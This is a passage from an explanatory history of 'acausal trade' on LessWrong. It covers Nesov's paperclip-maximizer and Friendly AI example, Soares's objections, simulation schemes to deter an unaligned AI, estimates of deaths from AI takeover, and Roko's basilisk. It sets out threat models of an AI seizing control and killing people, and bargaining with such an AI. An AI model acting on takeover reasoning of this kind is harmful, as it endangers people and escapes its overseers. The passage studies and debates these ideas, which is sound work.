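None of these results covers Dai's original scenario, in which neither machine can show its code to the other. Agents in different possible worlds can't show each other their code either. A can imagine a program that would cooperate with it and prove that the two would cooperate, but it can just as easily imagine programs that would not. A therefore has to weight the proof by the probability that its partner is such a program and has correctly worked out A's code. Suppose A thinks that 60 percent of possible partners use a suitable rule, that half of those have worked out A's code correctly, and that all other partners will do the same thing whatever A does. Then *g* − *k* is 0.3, just short of the one third needed in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, so A should defect.

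One response is to look for partners who resemble oneself. Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that taking the values of distant civilisations into account makes it more likely that some of their inhabitants do the same for us. The partners do not need each other's code, but they must be "sufficiently similar", and Dai and Yudkowsky could not agree on how much similarity is sufficient.

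*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), a later paper by Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, shows that agents can cooperate when they see only a single number measuring how similar they are. This allows the same cooperative outcomes as full access to each other's code, and agents trained with simple machine-learning methods learned to cooperate. However, someone still has to supply a number the agents can trust, and agents in separate worlds have no one who can do this.

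*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) studies agents that have to predict their own actions as well as the rest of the world. Such an agent is uncertain about itself, so its actions are also evidence about others that run similar algorithms. This permits forms of cooperation unavailable to agents that treat their own choices as separate from the world. The paper formalises something close to what Yudkowsky described in 2009. But its agents are idealised, and they share an environment in which they can learn from what they observe, whereas Nesov's trading partners never observe each other.

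In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch proposed a way to make the guess easier. He argues that civilisations out of contact would have little use for detailed simulations of one another. They would do better to reason in general terms about what a wide range of civilisations could accept, and would arrive at shared norms, such as respect for others' boundaries, more readily than at individual trades. That would avoid some of the trouble over bargaining, since a norm simple enough for everyone to think of doesn't have to be worked out separately for each pair. The problem of the lone defector remains, because a civilisation that has correctly identified the norm still gains by breaking it, unless its own compliance makes the compliance of others sufficiently more likely.

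## The standard example: a Friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer that never coexist

Nesov at first called the two agents in his fork A and B. Soon after, in the same 2009 thread, he replied to Dai's suggestion of a global trade by describing a paperclip maximizer that has taken over its world and a Friendly AI that people might have built instead. Each AI rules only in the world where the other never existed.

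### Looking back after a victory

In Nesov's story, the maximizer wipes out humanity before it works out how a reflectively consistent agent should decide. It then realizes that history could have led to a Friendly AI instead, and sets aside part of its world for human values. It restores humanity from whatever information survived, which amounts to building a Friendly AI after all. In return, the Friendly AI in the world where history went the other way devotes part of its resources to paperclips. People would get "a slice of the future" even if they failed to build a Friendly AI, and the size of the slice would depend on how likely they had been to succeed.

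Nesov came back to the idea in the forum's open thread of June 2010, where he modelled it on counterfactual mugging. The parts correspond as follows:

| Counterfactual mugging | The two AIs |
|---|---|
| The coin toss | Whatever settled which AI people built |
| Tails: Omega asks for $100 | People built the unfriendly AI |
| Paying the $100 | The unfriendly AI gives a small share of its world to human values |
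| Heads: Omega pays $10,000 | People built the Friendly AI, which gives a share of its world to the unfriendly AI's goals |

The example consists of two counterfactual muggings, with each AI playing Omega to the other. Omega pays because the puzzle says it does, but a Friendly AI that controls its world has to give something up for the sake of a world that never became actual. It therefore needs the same kind of reason to pay as the person who has just heard that the coin landed tails. Neither AI is stipulated to be a perfect predictor, as Omega is, so each has to work out what a mind it has never encountered would do.

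Nesov credited Rolf Nelson, who in 2007 had proposed a way to deter a rogue AI. A Friendly AI would simulate the rogue AI that people might have built instead, reward it if it let them live, and shut it off if it did not. A real rogue AI would be unable to tell whether it was the simulated one, so it would have a reason to let people live. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson noted that the philosopher Adam Elga had made a similar argument about a human villain, Dr. Evil, and had concluded with some discomfort that a rational agent should let itself be deterred.

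Nesov's version doesn't need the simulation. His maximizer may know perfectly well which world it is in, and it pays anyway.

### Is an unfriendly AI better than none?

In the June 2010 comment, Nesov compared three outcomes: a Friendly AI, an unfriendly AI, and "Doom", a disaster that ends civilisation and leaves no AI in charge. The Friendly AI was by far the best. But Nesov reached the surprising conclusion that an unfriendly AI was much better than Doom, because it could trade with the Friendly AIs of other possible worlds, whereas Doom would leave nothing that could trade. On this view, anyone who could replace some probability of Doom with the same probability of an unfriendly AI should do so, if the chance of a Friendly AI fell only negligibly.

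Replacing Doom with an unfriendly AI would help only if it barely reduced the chance of a Friendly AI. Suppose trade secures 1 percent of what a Friendly AI would achieve for human values, after deducting what the Friendly AI gives up in the trade, and Doom secures nothing. Shifting 10 percentage points of probability from Doom to unfriendly AI is then worth about as much as adding 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a Friendly AI. If the shift lowers that chance by more than 0.1 points, it does harm. In a related discussion, a participant added that it is never good to make an unfriendly AI more likely by making a Friendly one less likely, because if people don't create Friendly AIs, nobody else will, and the unfriendly ones will have no incentive to give people anything.

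Some readers questioned the comparison. One doubted that a future without a single ruling AI had to be a disaster, since nobody had properly studied futures with many independent agents. Another pointed out that an unfriendly AI might overrun nearby aliens who would otherwise have built a partly friendly AI, although those aliens would have some bargaining leverage over it.

Asked later whether he still agreed with the comment, Nesov said it remained his best guess but he was "significantly less certain". He said that other analogies gave a different answer and that his own argument was not much more rigorous than they were. He also didn't see how anyone could use the conclusion. A reader suggested building an unfriendly AI in advance, keeping it in "an encrypted glass case", and releasing it if doom became certain, but conceded that this could easily go wrong.

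### Probability as bargaining power

In 2009 Nesov said that an AI's preferences count in the deal roughly in proportion to the probability that somebody would have launched an AI with those preferences. On his view, human values get a share only because people's efforts gave a Friendly AI a real chance of existing, and "humans in themselves claim no power". Dai took this to mean that probability helps determine an agent's "bargaining power".

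The probabilities of the two worlds affect the rate at which the AIs would trade resources. Resources in a world with probability 0.1 add one ninth as much to an AI's expected utility as the same resources in a world with probability 0.9. Nobody in the thread worked through an example, but a simple one shows that a difference in probability doesn't give the two AIs a reason to trade.

Suppose the unfriendly AI's world has probability 0.9 and the Friendly AI's has 0.1. The worlds have equal resources, each AI cares about both worlds, and each values resources linearly at the same rate, so that twice as much is twice as good. If the unfriendly AI gives away a share *x* of its world and the Friendly AI a share *y*, their expected utilities change by

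- unfriendly AI: 0.1*y* − 0.9*x*
- Friendly AI: 0.9*x* − 0.1*y*.

The two changes always add up to zero, so one AI can gain only what the other loses. If the Friendly AI gave up its entire world in return for a ninth of the other, both would be as well off as before. Other probabilities change the terms of the trade but not this result. Nesov avoided this problem in his fork by assuming that each agent could produce more of what the other valued than of what it valued itself, and the two AIs need some similar source of gain.

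Diminishing returns can make a trade worthwhile. Suppose paperclips are valued as before, but humans value a share *s* of a world at √*s*, so the first resources matter much more to them than the last.

| | Unfriendly AI expects | Friendly AI expects |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.1 × √1 = 0.10 |
| Unfriendly AI gives 1%, Friendly AI gives 19% | 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.91 | 0.9 × √0.01 + 0.1 × √0.81 = 0.18 |

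Both AIs gain from the trade, and the gain is large by the standard of human values. In the related discussion, a participant suggested that people might get most of what they want from a small part of the universe, and asked whether having all of it would be a hundred times better than having 1 percent. Someone answered that it might be, because a Friendly AI could trade whatever it didn't need in its own world. Some possible worlds might also have far greater resources than ours, and their AIs might give a small share of those worlds for a large share of this one. On that view, a Friendly AI would use its own world mainly to trade for resources in others.

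The AIs can also gain if one of them can use few resources to supply something the other values highly. Suppose the unfriendly AI can spare or restore humanity by giving up a billionth of its world, and this is worth 1 percent of a whole Friendly world to human values. With the same probabilities and no diminishing returns, both AIs gain if the Friendly AI gives more than nine billionths but less than 9 percent of its world in return.

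That leaves plenty of room for a deal, but a minimum loss from cooperating could eliminate it. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson considered an unfriendly AI whose utility is linear in the resources it controls and which faces a significant minimum loss or risk from even a tiny change of behaviour. People might then be unable to offer enough to get any cooperation. If the minimum were 2 percent of the unfriendly AI's world, the Friendly AI in the example would have to give up 18 percent of its own, twice what the deal is worth to it.

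### Countless other possible minds

A contributor called orthonormal was suspicious of Nesov's story because the space of possible preferences is vast, and human values are a small and very complicated part of it. If the maximizer gave any extra weight to simple preferences, it would hardly consider human ones. Another commenter asked how anyone would calculate the probabilities. The maximizer might look back and find that some Friendly AI project once had a certain chance of success. But it could look back further, to a point when humanity might never have evolved, and human preferences would again be outweighed by all the others that might have existed.

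Nesov replied that the maximizer cares only about agents who hold unrealised preferences and are willing to help it in return, not about the preferences themselves. He also thought that information about the more distant possibilities might be too sparse or scrambled for anyone to coordinate with the AIs in them, so that most would average out to "nothing specific". A trade forms only if the possibility of a particular partner is clear enough, and it helps if the two worlds shared a history until recently.

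Requiring partners to reciprocate excludes fewer rivals than it might seem to, because any AI that has won control of its world has something to offer. Shared history excludes more of them. It also answers the point about complexity, because people who try to build a Friendly AI deliberately aim for human values, which makes an AI much more likely to have those values than their complexity alone would suggest.

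Looking further back also doesn't weaken the Friendly AI's position against this particular maximizer. If humanity had only a one-in-a-million chance of evolving, the probabilities of both AIs shrink by the same factor, and the ratio between them is still nine to one. Looking further back does add other possible partners with other requests. A maximizer could grant many small requests at once, so these rivals are a threat mainly if they want something incompatible with human survival, such as a different use for the Earth's matter.

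### Soares's objection

One participant in the related discussion initially dismissed bargaining because, once a single AI controls everything, nobody else in its world has anything to offer. The reply was that a scheme like Nelson's requires the other party to have control in only some of the possibilities the AI considers. The Friendly AI has that control in its own world, so it can bargain even though the people in the maximizer's world are powerless.

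The same distinction matters in assessing an argument that Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, published in 2022. He was responding to the hope that a paperclip maximizer would leave humanity a few stars or galaxies because it would follow a sufficiently advanced decision theory and therefore cooperate. He argued that agents following such theories cooperate only when doing so gets them more of what they want, so a maximizer that people build by accident gains nothing by sparing them and turns them into paperclips.

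A deal between an AI and its builders works only if their decision to release it depends on whether it would later keep its side. Suppose the builders see a 50 percent chance that it will give them half the universe, decide that an expected quarter is good enough, and let it out. They would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, and that AI would get twice as many paperclips as one that kept the deal. Soares argued that people who understood an AI's mind well enough to tell the difference could probably build a Friendly one instead.

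This is a strong argument against expecting an AI to reward the people who released it, but it doesn't refute Nesov's trade, in which the maximizer's partner is another superintelligence that may be able to predict it in detail. Soares separately objected that even with such a partner, each side would do better to spend its resources in its own universe. Making paperclips takes the fewest resources in a universe that a paperclip maximizer already runs, and creating flourishing civilisations takes the fewest in one with a Friendly AI.

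Whether that is right depends on what the Friendly AI values. If it wants as many happy people as possible, it can create them in its own world, and the linear calculation applies. If it wants particular people in the maximizer's world to survive, only the maximizer can keep them alive. Soares guessed that one big universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones. A commenter called this "astronomically wrong" and would gladly take a guaranteed utopia for 100 million people, including themselves and their loved ones, over a 99 percent chance of human extinction, whatever the other 1 percent offered.

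Another reader asked about nearby branches of the quantum multiverse in which humanity had succeeded. Soares answered that a 20 percent chance of success does not mean that 20 percent of branches succeed, because the result may already be almost completely determined even though people don't know which way. If success required 75 lucky quantum events, each with an even chance, everything the surviving branches had would barely be enough to buy one star for the others.

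How much the Friendly AI must give therefore depends on which probability the AIs use. At a probability of 2⁻⁷⁵, it would have to give about 4 × 10²² units of resources for each one it received. At 15 percent, it would have to give fewer than six. In 2024 a commenter argued for a figure closer to 15 percent, on the grounds that an updateless AI can ignore the facts that determine whether a civilisation like ours succeeds, just as it ignores the value of a digit of pi it has bet on. Someone who rejects updatelessness about mathematical facts has little reason to accept this argument.

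Soares also doubted that the survivors would know what to offer. If 1 percent of branches make paperclips, another 1 percent make giant gold obelisks and so on, the Friendly AI has to divide its resources among many possible partners. Dividing them doesn't in itself make the trade worse. With a hundred equally likely kinds of unfriendly AI, each gets a hundredth of the resources, but each one's world is also only a hundredth as likely, so what it gives up in return, weighted by that probability, shrinks in proportion. The loss comes from making things that no actual unfriendly AI wants, and it could be enormous if the Friendly AI guesses poorly.

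### Ten planets for one

A critic complained that much of Soares's argument was about getting half the universe, when the serious question was whether an AI would spend a millionth or a trillionth of its resources on humans. The debate resumed on that smaller scale in September 2024, when Yudkowsky calculated in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that an AI enclosing the Sun to capture its energy would lose only 4.5 parts in 10 billion by leaving a gap for the Earth. That is like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and he doesn't give people $77 just because he can afford to.

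The AI would give up little by sparing humanity, but it still needs a reason to do so. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, tried to supply one by developing Nelson's idea. He proposed that if humanity builds a Friendly AI and spreads through the universe, it should run many simulations of civilisations about to build their own AI. If an AI takes over in a simulation but reliably commits itself to leaving the humans on Earth alone, humanity gives it ten real planets, while an AI that does the same in the real world loses one.

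If an AI thinks it has a probability *q* of being in such a simulation, it expects to gain 10*q* planets and lose 1 − *q* by sparing people, so sparing them is worthwhile whenever *q* is above one in eleven. In Nelson's 2007 example, a probability above one in a thousand was enough, because complying reduced what the AI could otherwise expect by only a thousandth, while being caught in a simulation made it lose everything.

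Matolcsi considered the proposal basically the same as acausal trade, and acknowledged that the rescue requires successful worlds to give up planets they could have filled "with wonder and joy". This is a bad deal for a strict utilitarian who values every planet equally. Matolcsi was willing to accept this loss because ordinary morality also objects to the deaths of one's friends and their children.

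The AI may also lose more than one planet by sparing people, because doing so could delay its expansion into space. Matolcsi cited a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay makes about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies unreachable. Competition from expanding aliens might raise the loss to one part in 100 million. Matolcsi thought enough people would contribute to offer the AI one part in ten million. The proposal could still fail if the AI dismissed arguments about simulations, wanted something too horrible to give it, or had to kill people in order to win.

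Soares replied that an AI that cares about the outside world is not influenced by the number of its copies in simulations. He also thought the simulators would struggle to pick the right AIs. If their uncertainty about which unfriendly AIs arise in reality amounts to *N* bits, there are roughly 2<sup>*N*</sup> candidates, which is too many to simulate and reward. Matolcsi answered that the AI is just as uncertain about what arises in reality, so it can't use the details of its own world to work out whether it is in a simulation. If half of all civilisations succeed and each successful one runs two simulations in which an AI takes over, there are two simulated AIs for every real one, and an AI that knows only this should put its chance of being simulated at two thirds. Neither convinced the other, and they discussed a $100 bet to be settled by judges.

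In the same exchange, Soares restated a version of the proposal that works more like insurance. If civilisations agree to spend a millionth of their resources on rescuing one another, only one in a thousand survives, and the unfriendly AIs demand a thousand times the resources they use for the rescue, the victims still get a trillionth of an unfriendly AI's universe. Soares worried that nearly all the civilisations in such a pool might fail together, that others might outbid them, and that alien rescuers might misunderstand what humans wanted. He thought it more likely that an AI would store scans of human brains and sell them to aliens it met later, which is ordinary trade.

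### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), estimated that keeping humans physically alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually control. Keeping them only as digital copies might take a trillionth. Greenblatt thought it about 85 percent likely that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared about them a little or because someone else would compensate it. That compensation could come from aliens it might meet, from acausal trade, or from simulations, which could influence AIs too naive about decision theory to trade acausally. Greenblatt estimated that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people in expectation and had a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction.

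These figures combine several motives, so we can infer little from them about acausal trade in particular. One reader who considered the motives separately gave only about 1 percent to trade with branches where humanity had succeeded, for much the same reasons as Soares. The same reader gave 5 to 10 percent to trade with aliens of either kind.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin disagreed with Greenblatt about how people would die. Levin expected either relatively few deaths or extinction, because humans would fight back and were unlikely to be killed as a side effect of industrial growth. If so, an AI that spares them mostly gives up some of its chance of winning the fight. Lowering that chance by one percentage point means giving up about 1 percent of a world, ten million times Greenblatt's billionth. With the probabilities and values used earlier, the Friendly AI would have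 to give up 9 percent of its own world in return, which is the most it would be willing to offer.

The maximizer in Nesov's 2009 story avoids this drawback by fulfilling its side of the trade only after it has won, when it restores the people it killed. This works only if enough information about them survives the takeover and the Friendly AI considers the restored people worth trading for.

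## 2010 to 2012: where the term "acausal trade" appears and how it spread

LessWrong users discussed the idea of acausal trade in 2009 under other names. Nesov wrote that "possible worlds can trade with each other" and called the arrangement "counterfactual trade", and Dai asked whether it led to a "global trade". In June 2010, Nesov argued that an unfriendly AI was better than none and still called it a "counterfactual trading partner". The earliest use found of the exact phrase "acausal trade" is from July 2010, in an angry reply by Yudkowsky to a post that he deleted within hours. The post was about a threat, and readers who later came across the term often learned of the threat at the same time.

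### The earliest uses found

The word "acausal" was in use before the phrase "acausal trade". LessWrong's current page, *Acausal Trade*, credits Drescher, who published *Good and Real* in 2006, with an ethical system called "acausal subjunctive morality". Drescher's agents have to be identical or at least alike, so his system did not yet describe trade between minds with different goals.

In March 2010 Stuart Armstrong, a contributor to the forum, wrote up a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A reader who had attended the workshop commented that they were staying out of the discussion because they were "incredibly confused about acausal/timeless/counterfactual trade/blackmail". "Acausal trade" is one of the combinations in that phrase. The comment's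 date is uncertain, but it is probably from the same spring, because the commenter calls the workshop recent and Armstrong replied by promising an addition that the post now contains. The commenter explains none of these words, which suggests that people at the workshop already used them.

Yudkowsky wrote of "positive acausal trades" in a reply that an academic article, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, dates to 24 July 2010. The post he was answering, published the day before under the name Roko, may have used the term "acausal trade" first. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, describes part of Roko's scheme as acausal trade with unfriendly AIs in other quantum branches. But this may be RationalWiki's own wording, since the central paragraph it quotes from the post does not contain the term.

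This dating rests on dated posts and comments and on quotations from deleted ones, and it could easily be too late. Roko later removed all his posts and comments from the site, and Armstrong edited his post several times. The confused reader had heard of rough notes circulating at SIAI but couldn't get hold of them. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Drescher proposed the "agent simulates predictor" problem on a private mailing list in April 2010, and Slepnev published it only in May 2011. The term "acausal trade" could have circulated in private for just as long, so this evidence doesn't establish who invented it.

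### The countess and the baron

In Armstrong's example, which involves no distant worlds, a countess has had an affair with a baron, who threatens to reveal it unless she pays him. If the affair comes out, each loses 100 units of utility. If she pays, 10 units pass from her to him. The baron chooses a tactic, which is a rule for responding to what she does, and assumes that she will predict it and do whatever is best for her given that tactic.

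| Baron's tactic | Countess's best response | Baron's and countess's results |
|---|---|---|
| Keep silent whatever she does | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Reveal the affair whatever she does | Don't pay | −100, −100 |
| Reveal it only if she pays | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Reveal it only if she doesn't pay | Pay | 10, −10 |

The baron therefore chooses blackmail. He never has to carry out the threat, so it doesn't matter how much doing so would hurt him. Armstrong remarked that the baron might as well threaten to burn down his own palace too, provided he could commit to it.

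This result depends on the countess treating his tactic as a fixed fact. Commenters asked why she could not commit herself to refusing. If she will refuse whatever the baron does, blackmail leaves him 100 worse off and silence doesn't, so he keeps silent. Armstrong answered that the model showed only that a countess designed in a particular way can be blackmailed, not that every countess can. Yudkowsky called the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The baron chooses by working out how she would respond to each of his tactics, while she takes his tactic as given. They can't both be in that position, and the model doesn't determine which of them is.

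One commenter pointed to an older treatment of the question in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. The commenter summarised a threat as a claim that, if the other party doesn't comply, the person making the threat will do something that leaves both worse off. Parfit favours ignoring threats and keeping promises when everyone can see how everyone else is disposed to act.

### Roko's post and its deletion

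Roko's post of 23 July was titled *Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick*. The burden fell on donors to SIAI who believed its work was the most important in the world and felt guilty about whatever they held back. Roko was also arguing against Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, which LessWrong's own article *Roko's basilisk* describes as a hypothetical algorithm that would pursue human goals on its own in a way compatible with moral progress. Roko tried to use Yudkowsky's decision theory to show that an AI running this algorithm might behave horribly.

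The argument starts with the roughly 150,000 people who die every day. An AI that could save them would want to have existed sooner. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about the danger of human extinction and gave less than they could to prevent it, since people who foresaw the punishment would give more. It could simulate these people to predict what they would do, then make the simulated copies suffer for it. Roko thought this would be unjust, but "oh-so-very utilitarian", and wondered whether people who had thought about the possibility were the most likely to be punished.

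Roko's way out was to buy a lottery ticket, firmly resolved to donate the winnings. On the many-worlds interpretation, Roko reasoned, some branch contains a version of the buyer who wins, so the buyer has kept their side of the bargain for the price of the ticket. In the comments, Roko proposed replacing coherent extrapolated volition with a goal that ruled out "negative incentives" against people who try to reduce the risk of extinction.

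Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and wrote that people should not think about superintelligent blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive to carry out their threats. He thought there was an obvious equilibrium, to "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail", but added that proving this would take a better worked-out version of timeless decision theory. Within four hours he had deleted Roko's post and the whole discussion, saying it had psychologically damaged some readers, and had banned the topic. One protester then threatened to make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely each time Yudkowsky censored a post, but Yudkowsky did not give in.

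The ban lasted until October 2015. It removed the counterarguments along with the argument, so people who were worried had trouble finding reasons not to be. Yudkowsky later called the deletion "a huge mistake". Early in 2011 Slepnev gave the scenario its current name, Roko's basilisk, after the legendary serpent that kills whoever sees it. According to RationalWiki, 142 of the 1,606 people who answered the question in a 2016 survey of the LessWrong community had felt some anxiety about it. Another 189 had too, but said they worried about everything. The respondents were self-selected, so these shares may not hold for the forum's readers in general.

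### What would the punishment achieve?

The main objection is that an agent gains nothing by carrying out a threat that nobody's choice depended on. By the time the AI exists, each person has either donated or not, and torturing a simulation can't bring in any more money. An AI that follows causal decision theory would therefore never carry out the threat.

An updateless AI needs a longer answer, because it may carry out a costly policy if having that policy was worthwhile overall. Let *h* be the probability that someone donates if the AI's policy is to punish those who don't, and *k* the probability that they donate if it isn't. Let V be the value of the donation to the AI and C the cost of one punishment. Punishing is the better policy only if

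(*h* − *k*) × V > (1 − *h*) × C.

Suppose the AI gains 1,000 times as much from a donation as it loses by punishing someone, and the policy raises the chance of donating from 10 to 11 percent. The left side is then 10C and the right side 0.89C, so the AI should punish. Anyone who rejects this conclusion therefore has to argue that *h* and *k* are equal, not just that few people would respond to the threat.

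There are good reasons to think that *h* and *k* are equal. The answer turns on whether the person's choice depends on the AI's actual policy, and a person in 2010 had no way to work out that policy. Somebody who donated out of fear after reading Roko's post was responding to the post, and would have donated whatever the real AI's policy turned out to be. The countess, by contrast, can predict the baron's tactic. *h* also equals *k* for a person resolved to ignore such threats, which is the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's equilibrium.

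Yudkowsky also noted in the original discussion that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI with the opposite demands. In 2020 Roko accepted a similar objection, comparing the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should worship God in case God exists. The usual answer to Pascal is that many gods are possible and they would want different things. The AI in Roko's post was also supposed to be Friendly, so the suffering it caused would count heavily against the policy. Yudkowsky later wrote that he gave such behaviour a probability of about zero, and that if he had expected it from some design he would have built a different AI.

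### Telling a trade from a threat

The rule of accepting trades and ignoring blackmail is only useful to someone who can tell them apart. One participant, responding to Yudkowsky's insistence that Roko was wrong, could not see how to formally distinguish blackmail from any other bargaining. The participant wrote that either Yudkowsky knew more decision theory than he had published, or he was rejecting any theory that led to unpalatable results.

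Nesov took up the question in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, which others on the forum were citing by December 2010. He asked readers to discuss only blackmail itself and leave out powerful AIs. Recognising a threat requires knowing what the other party would have done by default, and Nesov suggested defining the default by how an agent spends resources. An agent may spend them on things it wants for their own sake, or only as a means to something else. The default would be the behaviour with less spending as a means to something else, though Nesov admitted that he did not see the idea clearly.

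It gives plausible answers for the earlier examples. In Nesov's fork, B's default is to keep its resources for its own goals, so A loses nothing if B refuses to give, and the arrangement is a trade. The baron wants the affair kept secret and would reveal it only to get money, so the arrangement is blackmail. Roko's AI is also a blackmailer, because it has no use for the punishment except to influence people.

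Nelson's plan to deter a rogue AI by simulating it is harder to classify, because whether it counts as a threat depends on the default it is compared with. Shutting off a simulated AI for killing people looks like a threat if the default is that the simulation keeps running. But a Friendly AI that did not want to influence anybody would not have run the simulation at all, and compared with that, the simulated AI loses nothing by being shut off.

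A reader commenting on Nesov's post proposed that blackmail occurs when three conditions hold: someone has made you worse off than the default, you can now respond in a way that is better or worse for them, and in the short term you would prefer the response that is better for them. The reply was that this test didn't define the default. Nesov asked whether "blackmail" refers to a feature of the situation or merely restates the decision not to give in.

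In another discussion, a contributor tried a standard from ordinary negotiation, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. By this standard, a blackmailer does something worse for himself than his best alternative in order to influence you. The baron's best alternative is silence, worth 0, and he threatens an act worth −100. An opponent objected that agents who can rewrite themselves can also change their alternatives. If the baron first trains himself to enjoy scandal, revealing the affair becomes his best alternative, and his demand for money counts as an honest offer to keep quiet.

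A comment under Armstrong's post had already suggested a way to close this gap. The countess should give in only to blackmailers who would carry on regardless of her policy and had not been deliberately made that way. The baron would then gain nothing from his training. But the countess would need to know both his preferences and how he came to have them, and an agent guessing at minds in other possible worlds would usually know neither.

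### New readers in 2011 and 2012

The forum's list of posts on acausal trade contains only three from 2011 and 2012. One is *How Many of Me Are There?* (April 2011). The earliest post on the list with "acausal trade" in its title is *AI-Box Experiment—The Acausal Trade Argument*, which Alexander Kruel posted as XiXiDu on 8 July 2011. In the AI-box experiment, one person plays an AI confined to a computer and tries to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to let it out. In his title, Kruel presents acausal trade as an argument for use in that game.

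Luke Muehlhauser's *Acausal romance* followed on 25 February 2012. By then a writer could use "acausal" in a new phrase and expect the forum's readers to understand it. The next entry on the list is from March 2015. The ban on discussing the basilisk was in force throughout that gap and may have helped cause it, although people kept using the term "acausal trade" in comments.

Other readers applied the new term to older material. In an undated reply to Nesov's June 2010 comment on unfriendly AI, which had not used the term, one reader asked whether he would write a survey paper on the decision theory of "acausal trade". Nesov answered that he was working in a direction that should eventually make such questions clearer, but he did not promise a survey.

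In June 2012, after a meeting of readers in Seattle, a contributor called jsalvatier asked a question in the forum's open thread and mentioned being unable to find a good introduction to acausal trade. The wiki already had an article on the subject by Joshua Fox and others. *Acausal trade*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates that article to 12 March 2012.

jsalvatier imagined a universe with a great many civilisations, most of them too far apart ever to meet. Many build AIs that use updateless or timeless decision theory. Each AI estimates what goals the others are likely to have and trades with them, and since there are so many others it gives up most of its influence over its own region. All the AIs then act as if they had "some combined utility function", in which the goals of any one of them hardly matter. jsalvatier found this surprising and had not seen it before, although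 it is close to the global trade that Dai had described three years earlier in different words.

The first objection was that an AI could not know the goals of others it had never observed. jsalvatier suggested that it could predict what kinds of planets exist and how life might evolve on them. The critic answered that evolution can produce almost any goal. In a Fisherian runaway, a preference in mates and the preferred trait reinforce each other until the trait is extreme, like a peacock's tail. An AI would need to find goals that were common enough to matter and specific enough to act on. jsalvatier replied that rare goals might still matter, because a one in a thousand chance of a million AIs with some goal averages out to a thousand such AIs. The critic pointed out that these numbers were invented, and thought the real issue was whether anyone could identify such goals just by thinking.

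Another reader thought it was a bad bargain to give up control at home for a little control everywhere. A simple case supports this. Suppose 1,000 AIs each have one of 1,000 equally rich regions, and agree to divide every region equally among their goals. Each AI gets a thousandth of every region, which adds up to the one region it started with. If it cares half as much about distant regions as about its own, its new share is worth about half as much to it as its original region. The trade needs some other source of gain, as in Nesov's example of two AIs.

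The same reader proposed that AIs should instead trade away their influence over distant places, which the AIs there presumably care about more. Humanity's AI would then have to leave aliens alone even if they ate their own babies, but the aliens' AI would have to leave us alone too. The reader's worst case was a trade with a species whose values opposed ours in every way, in which each species' AI exterminates its own species for the other's sake.

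Although the question contained no threat, one participant warned jsalvatier that it was unwise to speculate aloud about this subject before working through several rounds of implications in private. Another objected to encouraging such secrecy on a public forum.

### Different worlds, different times, or only distance

The word "acausal" covered several kinds of separation in these discussions.

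| Date | Use | What separates the parties |
|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | Nesov's "counterfactual trade" | They live in different possible worlds |
| Spring 2010 | "acausal/timeless/counterfactual trade/blackmail" | Nothing in Armstrong's example, where the two can talk |
| July 2010 | Yudkowsky's "acausal trades" and "acausal blackmail" | Time, since the AI does not exist yet |
| July 2011 | Kruel's "acausal trade argument" | Unclear from the title, as an AI in a box can talk to its gatekeeper |
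| February 2012 | Muehlhauser's "acausal romance" | Lack of contact, with worlds and times left open |
| Undated | The request to Nesov for a survey | They live in different possible worlds |
| June 2012 | jsalvatier's question | Distance within one universe |

Trade between parties at different times fits the word "acausal" least well, because the earlier party can still affect the later one. A donor can help bring an AI into existence, though the AI can't reach back in time to affect the donor. Someone on the forum asked why such a deal should count as acausal. People who want an AI that rewards its builders can design it to do so, and they expect the reward for the same reason they expect any other tool to work as designed.

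Readers still disagree about what "acausal" means. In the comments on *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a post from March 2026, one reader took it to mean that no information or influence passes between the parties, directly or indirectly, so each can only reason about the other. By that definition, jsalvatier's distant civilisations and Nesov's possible worlds qualify, but Roko's donors and their future AI do not.

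## March 2012: the wiki article and its definition

The LessWrong wiki's article on acausal trade dates from 12 March 2012, three months before jsalvatier asked the forum for an introduction to the subject. Joshua Fox wrote most of the article. Before it appeared, newcomers had to piece the idea together from comment threads by Nesov, Dai and Yudkowsky. The article gave a definition and a worked example. The Effective Altruism Forum later adopted the definition almost word for word.

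### Fox's text and the later additions

In September 2020, LessWrong's staff found the article while importing the old wiki to their new site and republished it as *Gems from the Wiki*. They credited Fox with most of the work and listed eight other editors, including Nesov and Muehlhauser. They did not say who wrote which sentence, but some of the text must be later than 2012. The section on decision theories mentions functional decision theory, a successor to TDT and UDT that dates from 2017. The reading list includes the 2014 paper on FairBot and Oesterheld's work on cooperation across a multiverse. It also dates Drescher's book to 1996, ten years too early.

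The definition and main arguments may well be Fox's original text, since they don't depend on any work published after 2012, but this doesn't prove it. They have hardly changed since 2020. The current version of *Acausal Trade*, which a user called Noosphere89 last edited in June 2025, differs from the republished one mainly in small corrections.

### What the definition requires

Fox wrote that in an acausal trade, "two agents each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing ...", even though they might have no way to communicate or affect each other and no direct evidence that the other exists.

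The requirement of mutual benefit excludes Armstrong's baron, whose blackmail leaves the countess worse off than his silence would.

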